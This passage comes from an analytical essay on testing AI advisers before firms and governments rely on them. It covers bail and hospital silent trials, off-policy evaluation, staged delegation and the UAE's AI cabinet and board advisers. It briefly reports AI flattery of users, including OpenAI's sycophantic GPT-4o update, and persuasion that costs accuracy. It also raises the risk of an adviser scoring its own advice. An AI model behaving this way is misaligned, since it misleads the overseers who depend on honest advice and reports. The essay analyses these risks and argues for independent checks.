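The best case for skill is strong, but the skill may not be judgment. A system can make money by reacting to news a minute before other bettors, or by finding two contracts whose prices contradict each other. Neither ability would help a board decide on a takeover. The report is also imprecise about the amount, because Alexander elsewhere says the company, Preseen, claims to have multiplied its money 100,000 times.

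The 25% is harder to assess without the period or the volatility. Suppose the portfolio beat safe investments by 25 percentage points in one year, with a volatility of 20%. A worthless strategy would do that well about 11% of the time, and if ten start-ups had tried, the chance that at least one succeeded by luck would be 67%. At a volatility of 10%, these chances would fall to 0.6% and 6%. The stock market is also a poor benchmark for a market-neutral portfolio, which can beat it by breaking even while shares fall. According to Alexander, the founder's company had also beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. This is the best argument for the founder, because luck is less likely to explain success in several different markets.

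Both companies could resolve most of these doubts without revealing how their systems work. Preseen could publish the exchange's statements for every account it opened, including any that lost money, with all deposits and withdrawals. The time and price of each bet would help show whether the system predicted events or reacted to news. For the share portfolio, an investor would need the start date, daily returns after costs, the amount borrowed and the number of other versions the company tried. That would be enough to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio.

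A company that no longer knows how many versions it tried can start a new record. It would commit to one system and announce a date from which an auditor would publish all of that system's returns, good or bad. The earlier trials would no longer matter, but investors would still have to count how many other companies had made the same commitment.

### Fewer bets and no price

The same calculation applies to the pump firm's directors, who have far less data. Suppose an investor's edge, or average profit on a bet, is 5% of the bet's standard deviation. If the investor makes 100 independent bets of equal size each year, the Sharpe ratio is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, and proof takes 16 years. With the same edge and four large decisions a year, the pump firm would have a ratio of 0.05 × √4 = 0.1 and would need 400 years. Both need 1,600 bets. An adviser with four times the edge would need only 100, but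 the firm would still take 25 years to make that many decisions.

Bridgewater's risk managers can also limit the size of a position and sell most of it within days if the system seems to be wrong. Human controls like these make it reasonable to let a machine trade, but they have no close equivalent in a takeover. The pump firm can't buy a tenth of its rival to see how the merger goes, and it can't easily sell the company once it has combined the factories.

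A market price also provides a benchmark. It already reflects what other investors expect, so earning more than the market return is some evidence of knowing more than they did. But there is no market price for the pump firm as it would have been without the merger, or for the licensing deal it turned down. Even if the firm's shares trade on an exchange, investors' reaction to the merger announcement isn't a dependable guide, since it gave little indication of the losses that Malmendier and colleagues found in contested mergers.

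The directors who approve a takeover have much more influence over how its results are measured than fund managers have over what counts as a gain on a government bond. They help decide which savings to credit to the merger, how to divide shared costs between the two businesses and when to admit that they paid too much. If the AI system that recommended the purchase also prepares the reports on it, the system can influence its own score. The directors should therefore write down how they will measure the results before they vote, and have an outside accountant calculate those measures three years later.

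## Shadow testing against judges and hospital clinicians

Most of a company's decisions have no market price, but the company can test an AI system on them before giving it any authority. In shadow deployment, the system records a recommendation for each live case, while people make the actual decision without acting on that recommendation. Courts and hospitals have the best-documented comparisons of this kind, partly because they handle thousands of similar cases a year.

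### What a jailed defendant would have done

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would return to court and avoid committing a crime. The court can check this prediction only for defendants who are released, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done.

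Shadow tests against judges face the problem of selective labels, in which the human decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces the difficulty to the data, which come from the same decision system that the testers hope to improve. The testers have no outcome for a defendant whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. They also can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something at the hearing that the records leave out.

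Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Using records of more than half a million New York City defendants, they trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Some judges release far more people than others, although they see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm pick the riskiest of them for jail, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. An invented example shows how the comparison works for 100 defendants per row:

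| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 10 more | 80 | 12 |

The algorithm chooses whom to jail only from people a judge released, so the court knows how they behaved and every number in the table is observable. In the real data, if strict judges had jailed the riskiest people first, they could have prevented as many missed court dates while jailing only 48% as many additional people.

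Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm decided every case. Missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to infer how those people would have behaved from similar defendants who went free.

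The comparison with strict judges has a weakness too, because judges may differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example about legal liability in which the stricter judge is also more accurate. Of 1,000 people, 600 were negligent and 400 were careful. One judge finds 59% of them liable, 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful. The other finds 51% liable, 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful. If New York's lenient judges were also unusually good at spotting the few defendants who belonged in jail, some of the success in the table's last row would be due to their skill.

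The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (Courthouse News, *can algorithms help judges make decisions*), which supports the view that some judges could do better.

### A judge with and without the recommendation

The New York gains come from simulations, in which the algorithm's choice always takes effect. A real judge might ignore its good recommendations and follow its bad ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of what happens in practice, run in Dane County, Wisconsin. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment rated each defendant's risk from age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond,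 which doesn't. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

The table covers 1,891 first arrests.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 24% of cases where the judge had. The recommendations therefore had some influence, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the decisions. They counted it as an error if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again, or allowed a signature bond for someone who was.

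The random assignment let them compare error rates without knowing what the people on cash bail would have done. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 defendants in each group, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who then behave well without recommendations, and to 620 with them. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge must therefore have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer such people in the group with recommendations, even though nobody knows how many still had to pay.

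The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for how well it would have done alone. Among defendants whose recommendation the judge didn't see, 195 received a signature bond when the algorithm favored cash bail, and their behavior was observed. Another 89 received cash bail when the algorithm favored a signature bond, so nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. Depending on the answer, the gap between the algorithm's error rate and the judge's could shift by up to 19 percentage points. The researchers narrowed the range by also using data from defendants whose recommendation the judge did see.

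Even so, they could conclude that the algorithm alone would impose more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. When they used new arrests as the outcome, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the algorithm was never clearly better. Meta's language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

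These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Llama 3 is far weaker than current systems. The results also don't contradict the New York study, which used a different algorithm trained on local records. But they show that testing a system alone can't establish how well people will decide with its help. The pump firm could test that by attaching the AI system's recommendation to a random selection of the routine proposals sent to its managers.

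### How a silent trial runs

Hospitals call shadow deployment a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery. On old images that the researchers had held back from training, it had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the share of random pairs that a forecaster ranks in the right order. The Canadian intelligence analysts scored about 0.94, and guessing would score 0.50.

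From August to December 2020, the clinicians treated new patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and stored its predictions where the clinicians couldn't see them. The team later compared the predictions with records of which infants had gone on to surgery. The AUC had fallen to 0.50, and the model had classified every kidney as obstructed.

The team first suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger on average, but adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, since the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, where the AUC was about 0.91.

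The silent trial revealed a fault that the test on old images had missed, and no patient came to harm. But the researchers defined a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, so they scored the model on how well it predicted the surgeons' decisions. If the surgeons sometimes operated unnecessarily, the trial would have counted correct advice to wait as an error. The trial therefore supports using the model to predict surgery, but it can't show that the model would choose better than surgeons.

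That problem is smaller when the outcome can be observed whatever the clinicians decide. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment in 2024 at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted on admission how long each child would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. All 1,052 admissions produced an actual length of stay to compare with the prediction, although clinicians still influenced it by deciding when to discharge the child.

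A silent trial can also expose mistakes in an earlier backtest. *DEPLOYR*, which describes Stanford's software for running models on live medical records, gives the example of a backtest that excluded patients for reasons nobody could have known when the prediction was made. A company would make the same mistake if it tested an AI adviser only on proposals that nobody later withdrew. In a silent trial, the system has to handle every proposal as it arrives.

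Hospitals can check more than accuracy during this stage. *Accelerating health system innovation* explains that Duke University's health system measures how many alerts a model would raise per shift and what each false alarm would cost. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends trying difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the system influences care. The pump firm could similarly give its system accounts with a year missing and check whether it flags the gap.

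But practice varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the system's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist. The review's researchers want silent trials to become mandatory.

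A shadow test can easily end up measuring what is convenient instead of what matters. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians for 493 past admissions. The model's choices matched a set of prescribing rules more closely, but a clinician who broke a rule for a good reason would still have been marked down. The study didn't measure whether patients would have recovered faster or had fewer side effects, and it warns against reading the result as clinical superiority.

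### The Epic sepsis model

One widely used model shows what can happen when hospitals skip this stage. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their hospital's patients in 2021, they measured 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

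Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate without giving doctors new information. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

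Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own patients' data, and it uses an internationally agreed definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right.

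The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than expected. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

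Wong and colleagues couldn't run a silent trial of both versions, because the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. The new model's alerts were therefore live during the test, which may have improved its score. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to help identify sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. But an organization that wants a comparison free of this effect should run it before its staff rely on the system.

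### Judging one policy by another's decisions

A silent trial works well for a prediction such as sepsis, where the outcome can show whether the system was right. A recommendation is harder to score, because its result is visible only if people happened to make the same choice. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how a system would have done from the cases where they did:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ (outcome / p)

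The sum covers the cases in which the system and the people chose the same option, and n is the total number of cases. Here p is the probability that people would make the choice they made in a case like that one. Dividing by p corrects for agreement being more common in some kinds of cases than in others.

For example, the pump firm has 200 service contracts to renew, half with large customers and half with small ones. It offers discounts to 80 of the large customers and 20 of the small ones, chosen at random. A discounted renewal earns an average of $10,000 from a large customer and $2,000 from a small one. The AI system recommends a discount for everyone, so it agrees with the firm's choice in 100 cases.

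The plain average over those 100 cases is $8,400, which is too high because 80 of them involve large customers. The weighted estimate is

(80 × $10,000 / 0.8 + 20 × $2,000 / 0.2) / 200 = $6,000

This is the right answer, since half of all customers are large and half are small. Each small customer who got a discount counts five times, to represent itself and the four others who didn't get one.

Now suppose the firm never gives small customers a discount. They drop out of the sum, and the estimate becomes $5,000 regardless of what discounts for them would have earned. The true average would be $6,000 if those discounts would have earned $2,000 each, or $3,000 if they would have lost $4,000 each. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states the condition the firm has violated, which is that people must have some chance of choosing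 every option the system would choose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the formula gives zero in the extreme case where people never choose what the system recommends.

Rare choices also cause problems. If the firm gave only 1% of small customers a discount, one lucky renewal among them would count 100 times in the estimate. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) notes that this kind of weighting often fails for prices because companies set them with little randomness. The firm could leave out the customers it has no evidence about, but *DOLCE* (2025) warns that such remedies usually change which population the estimate describes. Here, the estimate would cover the AI system's performance with large customers only.

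The formula also needs the right value of p, which the firm knows here because it chose at random. If its salespeople had instead offered discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave, and nobody had recorded that impression, confounding could distort the estimate.

### Ninety agreements and ten disputes

Executives don't choose at random, and they may never try an AI system's recommendation when they disagree with it. Suppose the pump firm records the system's advice on 100 decisions, and the advice matches the executives' choice on 90. Of those 90, 63 turn out well. The firm follows the executives on the other ten, and four turn out well.

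The executives therefore succeeded 67 times. The system would have succeeded 63 times plus somewhere between zero and ten, since nobody tried its option in any of the disputed cases. It could be anywhere from four percentage points worse than the executives to six points better. Even with 1,000 decisions in the same proportions, the range would be just as wide.

The weighting formula gives the system 63% because it counts the ten disputed cases as failures. Excluding those cases gives it 70%, but only on decisions where the system and the executives agreed, so the executives also get 70%.

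A 90% agreement rate with the executives is a poor proxy for judgment. A system that copied them perfectly would reach 100% and repeat all their mistakes. If the executives turn down 90 of every 100 proposals, a system that rejects every proposal will agree with them 90% of the time.

A firm can learn more from some disputes than from others. If the executives approve a small project that the system opposed, the firm sees how the project goes and can assume that it would have gained or lost roughly nothing without it. If they reject a project that the system favored, the firm never learns how it would have gone, just as the court never learned about the 89 people in Dane County. Takeovers are harder to judge whether the executives approve or reject them, because a firm that doesn't buy its rival may end up competing with a stronger one.

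The directors should still read the ten disputes closely. They can check whether the system noticed a risk the executives missed, and they can score any forecasts it attached to its advice. But to learn whose choices lead to better results, they have to act on the system's advice in some of these cases.

### Tossing a coin on close calls

The least risky cases to try are close calls, in which the executives see little difference between the two options. If they let a coin decide, they expect to lose little either way, and each option gets a fair test.

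A firm can run the test on fewer decisions if it randomizes only the disputed ones. Suppose the system's option succeeds in 70% of disputed cases and the executives' option in 50%. To detect this difference with 80% power, the firm needs about 90 disputes decided each way, or 180 in total. If one decision in ten is disputed, the firm would need about 1,800 decisions to get that many. If it let the system make a random half of all its decisions, the cases where both agree would reduce the difference to two percentage points, and the firm would need about 16,800 decisions.

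A company that sends out 2,000 price quotes a year could collect the 180 disputes within a year if it settled nearly all of them by coin toss. If the system's true advantage in disputes is only five points, the company would need more than 3,000 disputes. A board that makes four large decisions a year makes too few to run either test.

If a system acts only above a certain score, a firm can get similar evidence without tossing a coin. *DEPLOYR* suggests this for hospital models that alert staff only when a patient's risk passes a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in how they fare is probably due to the alert. The pump firm could have the system rate every request for customer credit, grant credit at ratings of 70 or higher, and compare customers rated 69 with those rated 70.

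Both methods mainly provide evidence about borderline cases. A system might choose well when the options are almost equal and still be badly wrong when the executives strongly disagree with it. The executives could also avoid an embarrassing comparison by calling only trivial disputes close. To prevent this, the firm can have them rate both options before seeing the system's advice, and toss the coin whenever the ratings differ by less than an amount fixed in advance.

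### Starting with small decisions

A firm can also delegate in stages, starting with decisions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse. The pump firm might let the system choose suppliers for orders under $5,000, where a bad choice costs little and the firm can switch suppliers the next month. Before starting, the firm should write down which results would justify raising the limit to $50,000 and which would end the arrangement. It should also keep giving a random tenth of the orders to its staff. Otherwise it will lose its basis for comparison as soon as it relies on the system, as the hospitals did with sepsis alerts.

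Hospitals offer less guidance on what to do when a system stops working well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many studies call for clear ownership and a plan for retiring a model, but found little direct evidence of how organizations do this. The pump firm should therefore name someone who can stop the delegation, and make sure that the purchasing staff stay practiced enough to take over.

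The main objection to this approach is that small decisions may not resemble large ones. The system can learn from thousands of earlier orders for bearings, and a supplier who loses an order rarely retaliates. A takeover has few precedents, and the rival's owners, the regulator and other bidders will react to it. A choice of supplier also can't bankrupt the firm, so a long run of good choices doesn't show how the system handles a small risk of ruin. The system might also behave differently once people trust it with larger decisions.

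The medical evidence partly supports this objection. The Toronto model failed on the same task in the same hospital because of a file format, and the sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals detecting the same condition. Going from choosing a bearing supplier to buying a competitor is a much larger change than either of these.

Small decisions are still a useful screen, because the directors have good reason not to trust a system with a takeover if it can't choose suppliers. They can also check whether the system's advantage over the staff lasts as the stakes rise. Suppose it beats the staff by eight percentage points on orders under $5,000, by five on orders up to $50,000 and by one on contracts up to $500,000. The directors would then have no reason to expect it to beat them on a $200 million acquisition. If the advantage had stayed at eight points throughout, they would have some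 reason to give its advice more weight, but still no evidence of how well it anticipates a rival's response to a bid.

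## AI advisers appointed to a cabinet and a company board

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has appointed an AI adviser to its cabinet and federal boards, and International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, has appointed one to its board of directors. Neither has published evidence that its system gives good advice.

### The UAE cabinet

In June 2025, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet. From January 2026 it would also advise a ministerial council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would analyze decisions in real time and give technical advice. The announcement included no test results.

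Two months earlier, the cabinet had also approved using AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. The government promised in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* that this would speed up law-making by up to 70%. Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter written partly with AI, later reported the 70% as an achieved result and wrote that the National AI System had completed successful trials in the cabinet. Both claims may be true, but the official announcements support neither, and faster law-making wouldn't show that the laws were better.

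An undated official page, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes the system as a member of all these boards, and Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* dates its deployment to January 2026. There appears to be no public account of what it has recommended, how often the boards followed its advice or how that advice turned out.

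On September 2, 2026, the cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialized AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations based on approved sources. The announcement does not specify how this system relates to the National AI System. At the same meeting, the cabinet extended an AI curriculum to all schools and cited a pilot program with positive results, but it mentioned no pilot for the Cabinet AI Advisor.

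The government may have tested both systems privately. It had about six months between the first announcement and the planned start, which is long enough for a silent trial, and it has good reason to keep cabinet papers confidential. But it could publish the number of cases and the average score without revealing the papers, and until it does, outsiders have no test results to evaluate.

The cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, to keep work going and make decisions faster. The official description doesn't establish whether ministers consider each decision afresh, so it's unclear whether the system only advises them or decides for them. An AI specialist quoted in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) says people remain responsible for checking the inputs and for the final decision.

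Supporters of the project also want checks. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), a member of a national program for Emirati experts calls for transparency, verification and accountability. Another says decisions should be judged by their results and expects AI to help by tracking progress, delays and risks. Such tracking could confirm that a ministry opened 50 clinics on time without showing that they were a better choice than training more nurses. If the system that recommended the clinics also tracks them, the tracking isn't an independent check on its advice.

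### Aiden Insight at IHC

IHC created a board seat for an AI observer called Aiden Insight in February 2024. The company was worth $238 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2024), and was the largest listed firm in the UAE. The seat carries no vote, as the Abu Dhabi Media Office notes. Kole (2024) notes in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures had given an AI system called Vital a place on its board a decade earlier.

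IHC (2024) presented Aiden, built by the Emirati AI company G42 with Microsoft, as a source of insights and risk assessments. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both IHC and G42, so G42 wasn't independent of its customer, and an outside test would have been especially useful. IHC doesn't appear to have published one before or since the appointment.

IHC's published accounts of Aiden consist of praise and general advice. After Aiden's first board meeting in May 2024, IHC praised its "exceptional analytical capabilities". That November, IHC reported that Aiden had recommended collecting customers' debts more actively, improving corporate governance and using more AI. A new version in 2025 advised the company to monitor its exposure to technology and energy markets and, according to IHC (2025), to integrate Aiden's own insights throughout its governance.

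This advice may be sensible, but it is too vague to score. Aiden could have added, for example, that collecting debts more actively would cut the average payment delay from 90 days to 70 by the end of June.

IHC's November announcement presented the recommendations alongside the company's results for the first nine months of 2024, when revenue rose by 49.4% and profit after tax by 18.3%. Aiden attended its first board meeting four months into that period and made these recommendations after the period ended, so the recommendations can't have caused the growth.

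Outsiders can't easily test Aiden. *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC* (Reddy, 2024) reports that IHC told the newspaper Aletihad that the system is deeply integrated with the company's internal data. That should make Aiden's advice more relevant, but it also means that only IHC can check the advice properly. IHC's published plans for 2025 included new features and a better voice, which would make Aiden easier to use without making it more accurate.

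### What boards look at instead

When an AI adviser has no track record, directors and ministers have to judge it by a proxy, something else they can observe. Benchmark scores are the most respectable proxy. They measure real abilities, but those abilities may not be closely related to giving advice. In the Freeciv games, for example, Kimi K3 forecast well but gave advice that made plans worse.

Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied a website that ranks models by having people vote for the better of two answers, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high.

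A fluent, confident explanation impresses people in a meeting more than a benchmark score does, but it is weaker evidence of the system's judgment. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Debate champions learn to argue for whichever side they are given, so a system that outdoes them could presumably make equally strong cases for and against buying a rival, at least one of which would mislead the board.

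Training for persuasion can reduce accuracy. In an earlier study with almost 77,000 participants, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study concerned political arguments, and a board that checks figures may be harder to mislead. But directors shouldn't treat being convinced by an adviser as evidence that it is right.

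People also trust advisers who agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them. The National (2026) reports that the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor takes national priorities into account and connects new topics to past cabinet decisions. Ministers need advice that fits their goals, but an adviser that treats earlier decisions as a guide may be slow to point out that one of them was a mistake.

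Adoption by others is the easiest proxy to observe. It is good evidence if each new user tested the system separately, but later adoptions add no evidence if those users all relied on the first user's reputation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers found that it missed most cases.

The UAE government wants AI agents to handle at least half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years, according to 24.ae. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that the council held its first meeting with an AI platform two weeks after the cabinet's adviser was launched. In November, the cabinet presented another platform, described in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). When officials have an adoption target, the number of bodies using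 AI mostly shows how well they are meeting it.

### How a proxy loses its value

Goodhart's law says that a proxy often works well until people start to aim for it. Suppose a board rates advisers' memos, and each rating is the sum of two unrelated qualities, judgment and polish, which vary equally between advisers. The ratings are then a useful guide to judgment, with a correlation of 0.71. If some vendors start training their systems heavily for polish, its standard deviation may grow to three times that of judgment. The correlation would then fall to 0.32, even if every adviser's judgment stayed the same.

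If every vendor adds the same amount of polish, the ranking stays the same, but a board that accepts any adviser rated at least eight out of ten will accept some it would have rejected before.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. The ratings, which had seemed a reasonable measure of helpfulness, also reward agreement, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It scored well on the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

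Users noticed that failure quickly because the flattery was obvious. A strategic adviser trained on directors' approval could learn subtler flattery, such as recommending the acquisition the chief executive already favors and supporting it with excellent analysis. The directors would probably rate it highly for years before the acquisition's results came in.

### Gans's model of an AI strategist

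In *AI as Strategist* (2025), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models how an AI adviser gains influence. He assumes that an AI is more confident, and that managers follow it more often, where data are plentiful. He also assumes that human strategists win more agreement on decisions that depend on judgment and have few precedents, because they share experience with the managers and can tell a persuasive story.

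If the AI only advises, the chance that the manager makes the right choice is

r × a + (1 − r) × m

Here a is the AI's confidence in its recommendation, m is the manager's confidence in their own view, and r is how often the manager follows the AI. If the AI decides, the chance is a. Giving the AI control instead of an advisory role therefore adds (1 − r) × (a − m) to that chance.

The first two columns of the table use numbers from one of Gans's examples. The third uses the same stated confidence, but for a hypothetical AI that is right only half the time. The table leaves out the benefits of coordinating several decisions, which Gans also models.

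| | Supply chain | New market | New market, AI overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's stated confidence | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| AI is actually right | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Manager alone is right | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Manager follows the AI | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Right choice if the AI advises | 88.5% | 64% | 56% |
| Right choice if the AI decides | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Control adds only 1.5 points for the supply chain, because the manager nearly always follows the AI anyway. It adds six points for the new market, where the manager often ignores good advice. Gans's main result is that giving an AI formal authority helps least where its analysis is strongest. He expects control to be most valuable when the AI has a moderate amount of data, since an AI with very little data has little to offer. For decisions that rest mainly on judgment, he would keep human strategists in charge with AI support.

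The result depends on treating confidence as accuracy. Gans defines *a* as the AI's subjective confidence, then uses it as the probability that the AI is right. In the third column, where the two differ, giving the AI control loses six points instead of gaining six. A firm can check an AI's confidence against hundreds of supply chain decisions, but it enters few new markets and so has few cases to check there. In the table, the argument for giving the AI control is therefore strongest for the decisions where the firm has the least evidence that the AI's confidence is justified.

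Gans also suggests that a firm could first give an AI formal control, to overcome managers' distrust, and reduce that control as they come to accept its advice. For strategic decisions this is risky, because the AI would have the most authority when its record was shortest. Starting with small decisions and extending the AI's authority as results come in avoids that risk.

His assumptions about whom managers follow are also uncertain, and he acknowledges that he extrapolated them from stereotypes about people and machines. AI has been found to out-persuade debate champions, which suggests that it can win agreement on questions of judgment too. In the third column, if persuasive explanations raised the manager's rate of following the AI from 40% to 80%, the chance of a right choice would fall from 56% to 52%. Plentiful data don't guarantee that people will follow a system's advice, since the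 judge in Dane County still departed from about a quarter of the recommendations based on risk scores.

Gans also uses r inconsistently, sometimes for the chance that the manager independently reaches the same view as the AI and sometimes for the chance that the manager follows the AI's advice. The difference matters because if the manager had already chosen the same option, the advice changed nothing, yet the formula still assigns that choice the AI's higher accuracy. A cabinet that values its adviser because the two usually agree could be making the same mistake.

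Gans's paper, which he calls a thought experiment, is useful as one because it identifies what an organization needs to measure. He recommends documenting an AI's track record to build its credibility, but an accurate record could also lower it, which would help the people taking the advice just as much.

### The case for appointing first

The UAE and IHC have a reasonable defense. An adviser without a vote can't impose a bad decision, and ministers can easily ignore it. They also choose human advisers by proxies such as a famous employer or a confident manner, and few management consultants could produce a scored list of past forecasts. An adviser also can't build a live record until someone starts asking it for advice.

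The last argument is the strongest. If 50 federal boards each recorded ten of the system's forecasts a month, the UAE would have 6,000 in a year. These forecasts wouldn't be independent, but no human adviser could supply nearly as many, and a later backtest would be a poor substitute for them.

Fluency is better evidence of knowledge in a human consultant than in a language model, because a consultant usually needs years of study to speak fluently about port regulation. Fifty boards with human advisers would hear from many different people, but if they all used the same AI system, it could give them all the same mistaken view of next year's oil price. If the 32 specialists in the Cabinet AI Advisor run on the same language model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent experts.

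Ministers can ignore advice with little risk only if they can tell when to ignore it. Ignoring it may also become riskier for them over time, because a minister who overrules the system and fails has to explain why, instead of being able to blame the system. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) quotes the prime minister's aim of "faster and more accurate decisions". Speed is visible immediately, so ministers may feel more pressure to act quickly on a recommendation than to question it.

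### What to log from the first day

Using an AI adviser creates a track record only if someone writes down at the time what the system recommended and what the directors would have done without it. If the minutes record only that "the board considered Aiden's analysis", nobody can reconstruct either later.

| What to record | When | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, its instructions and the documents it received | With each recommendation | Crediting results to the right system after an update |
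| Each director's preferred option and main forecasts | Before they see the advice | Telling influence from agreement |
| The recommendation, the alternatives and dated forecasts for each | Before the vote | Scoring the advice, including the part the board rejects |
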